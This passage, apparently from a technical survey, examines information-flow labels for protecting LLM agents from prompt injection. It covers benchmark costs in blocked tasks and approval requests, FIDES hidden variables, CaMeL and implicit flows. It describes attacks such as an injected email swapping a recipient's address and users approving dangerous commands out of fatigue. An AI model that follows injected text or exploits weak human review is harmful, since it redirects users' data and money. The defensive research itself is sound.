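Xu and colleagues also tested their method on an agent under attack in AgentDojo, using 120 tool calls with 517 input–call pairs. The method removed half of the labels that came from inputs with no influence on the call. This confirms that agents over-taint, but the removed labels could be a large or small share of all labels, and Xu and colleagues report no figure for these calls comparable to the 12–14%.

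Research on saving context space offers indirect evidence that many old labels may restrict an agent because of text it no longer needs. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested coding agents with their older tool results masked. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agents solved 54.8% of tasks, against 53.8% when a language model summarised the history instead. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 35.6% and 36.0%. The paper concludes that recent context is often sufficient for software engineering.

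But an agent that can work without a text in its context may still be influenced by it. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) studied agents that search for information over many turns, where tool results make up most of the final context. The method replaces older results with a placeholder but keeps all the model's reasoning and tool calls, and the agent can open a masked page again. A masked page may therefore still affect the search through the model's notes about it. Success after masking shows only that the agent did not need to reread the page.

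Web agents seem to depend more on past observations. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that showing agents their observations from the past four or nine steps, rather than no earlier ones, improved performance for most models and settings. The history also tended to make agents repeat their previous action less often, and agents that repeated themselves less succeeded more often. An old page that stops an agent from pressing the same button twice has influenced its choice of action, even if none of the page's text appears in the next call. *Ghost in the Agent* counts this as implicit propagation of taint.

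Long histories probably contain more unwarranted labels than single calls do, but removing those labels would not free proportionally more actions, because one warranted label is enough to restrict an action. Suppose the context holds k untrusted results and each has a probability p of influencing the next action, independently of the others. The probability that none of them influences the action is (1 − p)ᵏ. For a single call with one untrusted input and p = 0.87, in line with the measurements by Xu and colleagues, that is 13%. For an agent with ten untrusted results and p = 0.2, it is 11%, even though four-fifths of the labels are unwarranted. With three untrusted results, it is 51%. These numbers are only illustrative, but perfect tracking would probably help most in conversations where the agent has read few untrusted results.

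## What the spread costs in blocked actions and approval requests

Alex's six-step task ended with two refused actions, both requested by Alex. Costa and colleagues measured how often labels stop legitimate work by running the basic planner on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with and without policy checks, and with no attacker present. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed over five runs for GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

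| Environment | Tasks | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks | o1, no checks | o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 87.6 | 17.1 |

When results are weighted by the number of tasks, the checks cut GPT-4o's completion rate from 82% to 41% and o1's from 81% to 45%. o1, the stronger reasoner, did better than GPT-4o in the workspace but no better in banking or Slack.

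The gap narrows when an attacker is present, because injections also distract an unprotected agent. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 62.8% of workspace tasks without checks and 43.4% with them. In Slack, it completed 67.6% without checks and 9.5% with them.

### Why travel escaped and banking did not

The damage depends on which tools a task needs after the agent has read something untrusted. Many travel tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as nobody receives data they aren't allowed to read, and no travel task broke that condition. Answering the user is also unrestricted, so an agent can read hotel reviews and recommend a hotel. But one travel task asks the agent to check a hotel's reviews and reserve a room if the rating is above 4. The reviews are untrusted and a reservation needs a trusted context, so the policy stops the basic planner from booking the room.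 The apparent gain from 70.0% to 73.0% is probably noise, since the first figure has a published margin of 5.5 points.

In banking, almost every task a user might want done requires a trusted context. The planner completed an average of exactly six of the sixteen tasks with each model, which suggests that the policy set the limit rather than the model.

Many of these failures are intended. Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a transaction. Anyone who could alter the file could then redirect the money. The file is benign in the benchmark, so the flow is harmless, but more precise tracking would still leave these tasks blocked.

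Slack is affected most because even its channel names count as untrusted. In one task, the agent must find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Once the basic planner has listed the channels, it is not allowed to add anyone to any of them. It can still send messages to permitted readers, unless a message contains an untrusted link, which an attacker could use to leak data.

### Counting approvals instead of failures

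These results treat every refusal as final, but a product can ask a person to approve the action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair, because earlier papers compared protected agents that could get no approvals with unprotected agents that, in effect, had unlimited ones. The unprotected planner completes 98.8% of banking tasks because it moves money without asking anyone. Real agents commonly ask. For example, GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code reads on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

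Their alternative is to count the approvals. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks, and let vᵢ be the number of tool calls in its run on task i that need a person's approval. Then

approval load = the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes unattended, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with a person approving whatever the agent needs. If an agent completes three of four tasks, using zero, one and three approvals, and fails the fourth after nine requests, its approval load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@∞ is 75%.

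The load excludes the nine requests in the failed task, on the reasoning that a user would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. In most failed runs, Kolluri and colleagues saw the agent repeatedly attempt actions that broke the policy, so the load understates how many requests a real user would see. An agent's load also falls when it fails tasks that need approvals, so loads are easiest to compare between agents with the same completion rate.

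The basic agent without and with labels meets that condition. It needs approval for every consequential action without labels, but only for actions that break the policy with them. Each pair in the table gives the value without labels first.

| Model | TCR@∞ (%) | Approval load | TCR@0 (%) | TCR@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 59.4 → 39.4 | 28.0 → 38.4 | 63.1 → 66.6 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 48.2 → 32.4 | 24.3 → 35.5 | 54.4 → 58.8 |
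| o4-mini | 70.1 | 48.6 → 34.6 | 32.8 → 42.5 | 62.9 → 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 52.0 → 40.4 | 35.1 → 43.4 | 63.2 → 66.2 |

On o3-mini, labels cut the load by a third, from about 0.8 approvals per completed task to 0.5. The share of tasks completed unattended rose by 11.2 points. (The paper's running text gives a rise of 9.7 points next to the o3-mini loads, but that is the o4-mini difference.)

The same rows show how often label creep still leaves agents needing a person. Without labels, o3-mini needed a person for 38.2% of all tasks (the difference between its TCR@∞ and TCR@0), and with labels it still needed one for 27.0%. GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison, needed one for 28.9%, so a better model did not solve the problem by itself. Hiding tool results from the planner and making the planner aware of the policy both raise TCR@0 further.

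Most of the remaining tasks needed just one approval. Allowing one approval per task raises o3-mini's completion rate from 35.5% to 58.8%, close to its maximum of 62.5%. But AgentDojo's tasks are short, and the labelled agent with o3-mini averaged fewer than four turns per task in every environment. In a longer task, the context stays labelled untrusted, so each further action that requires a trusted context needs its own approval.

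Web browsing is close to the worst case. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments on or upvotes posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They treated clicking, typing and opening a URL as consequential, and text written by other users as untrusted. An agent without labels needed about three to four approvals per task on GitLab and one to two on Reddit. Adding labels to the basic agent barely reduced the number of approvals, because the agent reads other users' posts along with the page and then needs approval for almost every click.

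### What happens after a refusal

A sample policy from Microsoft for posting in a chat channel looks up the channel's members and allows the message if it satisfies either the trusted-action or the permitted-flow rule. Otherwise, the policy asks the user for approval and lists the members who would gain access. Developers using Microsoft's agent framework can choose whether a violation triggers an approval request or blocks the call.

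A program that blocks a call can return the reason to the agent and let it continue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that works this way, though it checks actions with a language-model classifier instead of labels. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program prompts a person, or ends the process if nobody is there. According to Anthropic, a mistaken refusal leads to one retry, and the agent usually finds another way.

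Retrying is less useful when a context label causes the block, because the next call carries the same label. A retry succeeds only if the agent finds an action that the policy doesn't restrict, or sends its message only to permitted readers. Agents may keep trying anyway. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in locked-down environments, and runs that hit a block on network access averaged 10.5 denials.

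A block seems to cause only a short delay if something can lift it, but can make the whole task fail if nothing can. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents against attacks in conversation, includes a guard that holds back certain calls until the agent completes steps such as getting explicit confirmation. In 1,242 harmless episodes, the guard delayed 175 authorised calls before letting them through. It never approved another 147 authorised calls, and 100 of the 101 episodes containing them failed. This guard does not use labels, but an unattended agent with a tainted context is in a similar position because nobody is there to approve its blocked calls.

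Prompting a model to be suspicious, without enforcing anything, can reduce useful work about as much as enforced labels do, without providing their guarantee. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) tested a prompt that marked files as untrusted if an agent's skills (reusable packages of instructions) had created or changed them. The prompt instructed the agent to check such files against the user's request before acting on them. On 72 harmless tasks, the share of tests passed fell from 86.7% to 56.3%. Attacks still succeeded 59.1% of the time, down from 84.3%.

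### Whether people read the requests

Sending blocked actions to a person recovers the lost tasks, but it protects the user only if that person looks at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

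The testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact rates may not carry over to people protecting their own files. The study also appeared in an announcement of the product meant to replace these prompts. Still, other evidence is consistent with its findings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

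This weakens the security of any agent that handles over-tainting by asking the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues count no successful attacks partly because they assume that a person would stop a call caused by an injection. But an over-tainted agent asks mainly about harmless actions, so its user learns to approve them. Cutting the requests by a third should help, but it would not make people reliable reviewers, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

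Fatigue also affects which comparison is fair. Labels deserve credit for removing approvals if the alternative is an agent that asks before every consequential action. But according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. For users in those sessions, labels would add interruptions, and the drop from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking better reflects their choice.

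More informative approval requests might hold people's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. A program with labels can also show where the untrusted data came from or who would gain access to a secret, as Microsoft proposes. Microsoft has not reported whether users catch more attacks that way.

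### How much the benchmarks can show

The measurements come from a small number of artificial tasks, so a single banking task accounts for more than six percentage points. Results also vary between papers. With GPT-4o and no checks, the basic planner completed 82% of AgentDojo in tests by Costa and colleagues but 72.2% in tests by Kolluri and colleagues. The approval loads for GPT-5 varied between runs, with standard deviations of more than 13.

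The experimenters' choice of labels could raise or lower the number of blocks. The AgentDojo labelling treats internal mail as untrusted, so a company that trusted its internal mail would see fewer blocks. But an agent that keeps its history for a whole day would read far more untrusted data than one that starts afresh for each short task.

The benchmarks test confidentiality much less than integrity. WASP's labels covered only trust. Of the 27 tools that Costa and colleagues restricted, 21 had to satisfy only the trusted-action rule and five could satisfy either rule, so a confidentiality label alone could block only the tool that adds participants to a calendar event. If an agent's reader set shrank to {Alex}, these scores would barely change. Reader sets may also be too small to begin with, because the researchers inferred them from an email's sender and recipients, and people may have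 shared the email more widely.

There is even less evidence from real work. Microsoft has built labels into experimental versions of its products but gives no figures for how often they block users. Gregory and colleagues measured the loss of utility across many system designs, but in a simulator. The closest figures from everyday use are for Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Labels would probably block far more harmless actions than the classifier did, because they restrict an agent based on what it has read, whether or not the text was malicious.

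## Finer labels and results the planner does not read

The basic planner loses permissions because it reads every tool result in full, which many tasks do not require. An agent can forward an email without its planner reading the text, much as an LIO program can save a sealed paper without unsealing it. This requires tools to label the parts of a result separately, and the program around the model to keep parts with restrictive labels out of the conversation.

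### One label per field

In the design by Costa and colleagues, a tool can label each field of its result separately, and a label on a list or record covers everything inside it. An email from an authenticated sender, returned in a trusted context, could look like this:

| Field | Integrity label | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | T | Priya's address |
| Time | T | Tuesday, 9:14 |
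| Subject | U | the name #email0.subject |
| Body | U | the name #email0.body |

The planner sees who sent each email and when, which is enough to pick out Priya's latest email and forward it. The subject and body stay in the program's memory as hidden variables, which the planner can pass to other tools by name.

### How FIDES hides and expands

FIDES keeps the conversation, the context label ℓ, and a memory that maps variable names to labelled values. When a tool returns a value v with label m, the program runs the HIDE procedure on it.

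1. If m ⋢ ℓ, so that reading v would raise the context label, HIDE creates a new variable name, stores v and m under that name, and returns only the name.
2. If m ⊑ ℓ and v is a list or a record with fields, HIDE repeats the procedure on each part.
3. If m ⊑ ℓ and v is a simple value, such as a number or a string, HIDE returns v unchanged.

The program appends the output of HIDE to the conversation and queries the model again. The context label stays at ℓ because everything added is either a name that the program generated or data whose label m satisfies m ⊑ ℓ, which means that ℓ ⊔ m = ℓ.

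EXPAND does the reverse when the model requests a tool call, replacing each variable name among the arguments with the stored value and its label. The choice of tool, and any argument the model wrote out itself, carry the label of the model's reply, which is still ℓ. A single call can therefore combine a trusted choice of tool with an untrusted argument, which is impossible in the basic planner.

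The planner may also read a variable's contents. The variable's label then joins the context label as usual, and the restrictions apply again. After that, HIDE passes further untrusted results to the planner in full, because the context is already untrusted and hiding them would not change that.

### Alex's task with hidden variables

In the six-step task from earlier, Alex's agent could neither send the report to Nadia nor invite her to a review. Suppose that Alex's request names the supplier and a date for the review. With HIDE and EXPAND, the context label is (T, everyone) from beginning to end:

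| Step | Stored value and its label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the project emails | #emails: (U, {Alex, Priya, Nadia}) | allowed |
| 2. Look up Nadia's address | #address: (T, {Alex}) | allowed |
| 3. Search the web for delivery dates | #dates: (U, everyone) | allowed |
| 4. Have a separate model without tools summarise #emails and #dates | #summary: (U, {Alex, Priya, Nadia}) | allowed |
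| 5. Send #summary to #address | none | allowed: trusted choice, and Nadia may read the summary |
| 6. Invite #address to a review on Alex's date | none | allowed: trusted choice, and the invitation contains nothing secret |

The address no longer removes Nadia from the summary's readers because the program never joins the two labels. The address determines who receives the message but is not part of its text.

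In their experiments, Costa and colleagues hid results only when the integrity label was too restrictive, not when the confidentiality label was. With that setup, the planner would read the address at step 2, and its context would become (T, {Alex}). The summary could still be sent, but the program would block the invitation, which must also satisfy the permitted-flow rule.

### A trusted call with an untrusted message

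If each argument has its own label, a policy can require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allow an untrusted message. An attacker can still influence the message. For example, one of the emails might contain an instruction to leave out the delays, and the summarising model might follow it. Nadia would then get a misleading report, but the attacker could not redirect it or make the agent send anything else. A company can prevent this by requiring the message to be trusted too, but then the policy would still block the summary.

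The policies in the AgentDojo experiments were looser than this, because their trusted-action rule ignored the arguments, including the recipient. This matters little for the basic planner, whose arguments share the context label, but with hidden variables an argument can be untrusted while the context is still trusted, and the rule misses it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, relays an example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes replaces the address. The planner never reads the notes and calls the right tools in the right order, but the document goes to the attacker. A rule that checks only the choice of tool would allow this. The figures below for FIDES come from a policy that accepts untrusted recipients and account numbers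 if the planner did not read them.

### CaMeL: a whole program before the first result

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with the problem of Bob's address. Its planner receives the user's request but no tool results, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. To extract something from text, the program calls a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.

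The interpreter tags every value with its sources and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and calls the email tool. The planner wrote the reminder's subject and body from the user's request, so both are trusted, but the address comes from the email and is untrusted. Unless the address is already known to be safe, a policy that requires a trusted recipient then stops the call, or the program asks the user. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby and colleagues rebuilt this kind of agent in their own language and got the same labels. An injected instruction could not change the subject or body, and the recipient stayed untrusted.

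CaMeL's policies are ordinary Python functions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says that each function receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call. Such a function can express conditions that comparing two labels cannot. But *SPA* points out that security then depends on somebody writing every tool's policy correctly.

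Because the program is complete before any tool runs, a checker can examine it first, as the Dennings' compiler did. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite model and test rules such as "never send money to a tainted recipient". If a rule fails, the planner gets a description of the offending path and can try again before the agent makes any tool calls. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it rejects some safe programs, as static checks usually do.

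Tracking individual values is possible here because the interpreter, rather than a language model, moves the data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that the restricted Python has no user-defined or recursive functions, and that the markers are lost once a value enters a model's conversation. FIDES queries its planner again after every tool call, so the planner can change its plan or open a variable, whereas CaMeL fixes its program at the start. That program can branch on a hidden value, but the interpreter must then either label everything in the branch strictly or allow an implicit flow.

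### What a planner can do without looking

Hidden variables help only if the planner can manage without their contents. To say when it can, Costa and colleagues describe a task by the user's request, the available tools, and the set D of states that the stored data might be in. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls, ending with an answer, that solve the task. A task is data-independent if one sequence works in every state:

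⋂ S(d) over all d in D is not empty

Any other task is data-dependent. A call that passes a hidden variable has to count as the same call whatever the variable contains. Otherwise, even forwarding an email would be data-dependent.

"Send my three latest emails to Nadia" is data-independent. "Summarise them and send her the summary" is also data-independent if the tools include a quarantined model. "If one of them asks for a meeting, create the event" is data-dependent, because the right sequence of tool calls includes a calendar call only if an email asks for a meeting.

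A planner that never reads results can reliably solve only data-independent tasks. The first query contains the request and the tool descriptions, which are the same in every state d, so if the model's random choices are fixed, it always makes the same first call. The result enters the conversation under the same variable name in every state, so the second query is also the same, and so on up to the answer. The planner therefore produces the same sequence in every state. If that sequence always solves the task, it is in every S(d), and the task is data-independent by definition. The argument also holds when there is a quarantined model, as long as the planner cannot see that model's answers.

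FIDES shows the planner anything at or below the context label, so for FIDES the argument covers only states that differ in hidden data. It also matters what the labels cover. In the Slack task of adding Alice to the channel with the fewest messages, they covered the items in each list of messages but not the list's length. The planner got the channels as four variables and then fetched the messages of each. Every field of every message was hidden, but the planner could see how many messages there were, and one list was empty. The planner added Alice to that channel without learning its name. Anyone who can post in a channel can change the count, so outsiders could influence the choice although the context was still labelled trusted.

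Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand. The table gives the percentage of each environment's tasks.

| Environment | Data-independent, no quarantined model needed | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 0.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 18.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 19.0 | 38.1 | 42.9 |

A benchmark runs each task in only one state, so a planner can also score by guessing. According to the taxonomy, a version of FIDES that could neither open variables nor call a quarantined model should have failed every travel task, but with GPT-4o it completed 44% of them with policy checks on. It sometimes guessed which hotel had the best ratings. When a banking task required the price of a New Year's present, it picked the only payment dated 1 January. With o1, the same planner completed 4% of the travel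 tasks.

### How much FIDES recovered

The full version of FIDES can open variables and query a quarantined model. The table shows this version's completion rates on AgentDojo without an attacker, beside the share of data-independent tasks. Costa and colleagues regard that share as the ideal result under their policies.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
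| GPT-4o, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| o1, checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
| Data-independent tasks | 95.0 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 74.6 |

With GPT-4o, the basic planner's unweighted mean across the four suites was about 84% without checks and 42% with them. FIDES reached 50% with checks, so hiding recovered about 8 of the 42 lost points, or 11 of 41 if every task counts equally. The results varied widely by suite. FIDES beat the basic planner with checks by 22 points in workspace, 15 in banking and almost 28 in Slack, but scored 32 points lower in travel. With o1, the corresponding means were 84%, 44% and 61%, and hiding recovered about 16 of the 40 lost points.

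Hiding results from the planner also stops attacks by itself. Without policy checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES with GPT-4o, compared with 152 against the basic planner. None succeeded against the version that could not open variables, because its planner never read the attacker's text. FIDES still needs the checks because nothing else protects it once its planner opens a variable containing that text. With checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks.

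### Where the remaining points went

In banking and Slack, policy accounts for most of the remaining loss. More than two-fifths of the tasks there are data-dependent, and once the planner opens an untrusted variable to find out what to do, the policy bars it from making a payment or adding anyone to a channel. With o1, FIDES came within three points of the share of tasks that are data-independent in both environments, so a better planner would gain little there under the same policy. The remaining failures are largely the intended blocks described earlier.

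Few travel and workspace tasks are data-dependent, yet the share that FIDES completed with GPT-4o was far below the share that are data-independent. It confused variable names, made unnecessary calls, and used the quarantined model inconsistently, even though it could use it correctly. The effect was worst in travel because nearly all its tasks require a quarantined model, while the basic planner could read the reviews directly and policies rarely blocked it. In the workspace, hiding results from the planner does not explain the whole shortfall, since GPT-4o completed only 75% of those tasks when unprotected.

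FIDES also does not show its planner the labels of hidden values. In one workspace task, the planner must return a password reset link, and the mailbox holds two candidate emails from different senders. The planner failed to return the right link because it could not distinguish a trusted sender from an untrusted one.

Costa and colleagues give two figures for how much hiding results from the planner lowers performance when no policy is in force, 6.3 points in their introduction and 23.7 in their evaluation. Both are correct, but they are for different models. The 23.7-point loss is for GPT-4o, whose mean falls from 84.3% with the basic planner to 60.6% with FIDES. The 6.3-point loss, which the introduction quotes without naming the model, is for o1, whose mean falls from about 84.0% to 77.6%. In the workspace, o1 did better with hidden variables than without them, 77.5% against 70.0%.

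### Results from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues reran FIDES on AgentDojo in 2026, with models up to GPT-5 (2025). The table compares the share of tasks each agent completed without any approval (TCR@0) with the share the basic planner completed when a person gave every approval it needed.

| Model | Basic planner, unlimited approvals | One context label, no approvals | FIDES, no approvals | Part of the gap that FIDES closed |
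|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 38.4 | 50.3 | 35% |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 35.5 | 50.1 | 54% |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 47% |

Handling variables no longer seems to reduce task completion for the reasoning models. With unlimited approvals, FIDES completed 56.3% of tasks on GPT-4o, 16 points below the basic planner, but 78.9% on GPT-5, almost 7 points above it. However, FIDES did not reduce the approval load on GPT-5, which was 41.3 with FIDES and 40.4 with one context label, although FIDES completed more tasks.

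Hiding works best when no task needs the hidden text, as with the comments and upvotes in WASP. Kolluri and colleagues hid all text by other users from a version of FIDES that is also given the policies. The approval load fell to zero and no attack succeeded. With GPT-4o, the completion rate on the Reddit site rose from 36.1% to 55.6% because injected instructions no longer distracted the planner. Kolluri and colleagues report similar results for FIDES itself.

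The extra steps make FIDES more expensive to run. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 US cents with the basic labelled planner and 1.5 cents with FIDES. The increase was smaller for workspace tasks, from 1.0 to 1.7 cents. The researchers had not tried to optimise these costs.

*SPA* tests a policy that also checks the arguments. Its planner writes one complete plan per request, before any tool runs, and never sees a result. With gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks without flow checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about 53% of runs, typically because a plan fed untrusted tool output into a tool that demands trusted input. Of 949 attempted attacks, the checks stopped four that would otherwise have succeeded, all in banking. The benchmark gives the checks little to prevent, because its attacks consist mainly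 of instructions, which a planner that reads no results will not follow anyway. It seldom tests attacks like the one on Bob's address, where the attacker changes a value but not the plan. To recover some of the lost task completions, *SPA* suggests labeling individual fields and setting separate requirements for each argument.

Hiding results can also lower task completion on recent models. *APPA* compared two configurations built from the FIDES features in Microsoft's agent framework, one with label tracking only and one that also hid results and used a quarantined model. It tested them on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks involving threats such as poisoned memory and data theft. Under standard prompts, hiding lowered the completion rate from 55.8% to 26.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 72.5% to 65.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 70.8% to 40.0% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. On a second benchmark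 of longer office workflows, the changes ranged from −5 to +4 points.

These numbers need some caution because the researchers were promoting a competing system and wrote the FIDES policies themselves. They also acknowledge that their label-tracking configuration did not check the path from stored memory to the user. When labels block so little, hiding results from the planner can recover few points, and the planner still has to work with variables, as in AgentDojo's travel tasks. When the prompts encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions, hiding did reduce the attack success rate, from 25.0% to 5.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

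*APPA* left out AgentDojo partly because its tasks are short and end with a single goal. For the same reason, AgentDojo probably understates how much hidden variables help an agent that runs all day.

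## When the plan itself depends on untrusted data

Hiding a tool result keeps its text away from the planner, but the text can still affect what the agent does. Suppose Alex asks an agent to pay Marco's invoice for 400 euros if an email confirms Priya's approval. Alex's request gives the amount, and Marco's account number comes from a trusted address book. A planner that writes its whole program in advance might produce this:

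1. Fetch the latest email about the invoice and store it as #email.
2. Ask a quarantined model whether #email confirms the approval, and store the answer as #approved.
3. If #approved is true, pay 400 euros to Marco's account.
4. Add a reminder to Alex's calendar to file the invoice.

The payment contains nothing from the email. The amount and the account are trusted, and the planner wrote step 3 before any tool ran. If the program around the model tracks only explicit flows, it will treat the payment as fully trusted. But whoever wrote the email, possibly Marco himself, decides whether Marco gets the money.

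Secrets can leak in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a confidential staffing plan and sends Marco a standard invitation from the personnel office only if his name is on the list of redundancies. The text of the invitation is public and identical for everyone, but if Marco knows the rule, he can tell whether he is about to lose his job by whether he receives the invitation.

### A label for the current place in the program

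The classical remedy is a program-counter label, named after the processor register that holds the position of the next instruction. It is the join of the labels of all conditions that decided whether the current step would run. *SPA* computes the label of a step as

label of the step = pc ⊔ label of argument 1 ⊔ … ⊔ label of argument n

where pc is the program-counter label. At a condition with label c, the checker replaces pc with pc ⊔ c for both branches, because it cannot know in advance which one will run. A loop works the same way, with the label of the list in place of the label of the condition. For Alex's invoice, the integrity labels are:

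| Step | pc | Arguments | Label of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the email | T | T | T |
| 2. Ask about the approval | T | U | U |
| 3. Pay Marco | U | T | U |
| 4. Add the reminder | T | T | T |

If payments require trusted input, the checker rejects the plan because of step 3. It makes this decision before step 1 runs, using only the plan, the labels and the policies. The rejection therefore reveals nothing about the email's contents, unlike a refusal in the middle of a run.

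The label can fall again at step 4 because *SPA* does not let later steps use variables set inside a branch. This rule prevents the leak in Fenton's program, where a skipped assignment revealed the secret. But any work that depends on the outcome of a branch then has to move inside the branch, where every step carries the condition's label. For example, if a plan picks one of two hotels based on an untrusted review, the booking has to be in the branch too.

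In an ordinary agent loop, a branch never ends. Once the planner has opened #approved, any later choice may depend on it, so the context label works like a program-counter label that never falls. The reminder in step 4 would then be as untrusted as the payment. Running the branch in a sub-computation with its own label, as Zhou and colleagues do, would keep the branch from tainting the reminder, but the payment would still be untrusted.

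### The cost in ordinary programs

Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, measured how much faster labels spread when a tracker follows branches. They compared trackers of different strictness on 56 programs with known security problems. Plain taint tracking follows only explicit flows. Observable tracking also covers what a program writes inside a branch it takes. The strictest trackers add hidden implicit flows, which arise when a program skips a branch. In Alex's case, making the payment is an observable implicit flow, and withholding it is a hidden one.

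To compare the trackers, the researchers defined a Label Creep Ratio:

LCR = assignments of sensitive values / all assignments

The count covers variables and object fields, and "sensitive" means secret or untrusted. The ratio rose steadily during most runs. On average, it was 45.4% smaller with plain taint tracking than with observable tracking. In a program with exactly that difference, observable tracking would give about 1.8 times as many assignments a sensitive label (1/(1 − 0.454)). The ratio with observable tracking was only 0.3% smaller than with the strictest kind, which also tracks hidden flows. The highest ratio in each program averaged only 20%, because the policies targeted one known problem per program and few sources were sensitive.

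Plain taint tracking detected every vulnerability in the server-side programs, including all those that let an attacker inject code. Stricter tracking reported additional flows in five of these programs, all of them false alarms. Staicu and colleagues explain why with a program in which an attacker's text determines whether some constants are written to memory. If the program later executed one of those constants as code, observable tracking would raise an alarm, even though the attacker would control only whether the code runs, not what it is.

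The result was different for scripts on web pages that identify visitors by their fonts or find out which links they have followed. These scripts leaked the information only through observable implicit flows. Staicu and colleagues suggest this is because the people who write such scripts may be malicious, whereas the server programs were merely faulty, and because browsers already block the more direct routes. None of the 56 programs had a problem that only hidden flows could reveal, though the researchers did not claim their sample was representative.

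This suggests that, for agents, it matters who wrote the branches. A plan written from Alex's request before any tool runs is like the faulty server programs, whose programmers meant no harm. An agent that has read an injected instruction is like the scripts, because an attacker may have designed its choices to carry information.

### Explicit secrecy in FIDES

Costa and colleagues define explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES guarantees, for an attacker who can observe all public data in storage. Call two states of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, equivalent if they agree on everything public. Start the agent in d₁, and let g be the combined effect on storage of the path that it takes. Explicit secrecy holds if, for every such run,

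g(d₁) and g(d₂) are equivalent for every d₂ equivalent to d₁

The definition applies the same g to both states, so it does not capture whether the agent would have taken a different path from d₂. In the redundancy example, g sends Marco the standard invitation whatever the staffing plan contains. The public effect is therefore the same, and the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. Checking non-interference would mean running the agent again from a state in which Marco is not on the list. The agent would then send nothing, and the difference would expose the leak.

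Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too restrictive because it would stop an agent that had read Alex's private calendar from posting anything in public, even a message unrelated to the calendar. They point to web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks data flows on Android phones, as systems that also settled for a weaker guarantee.

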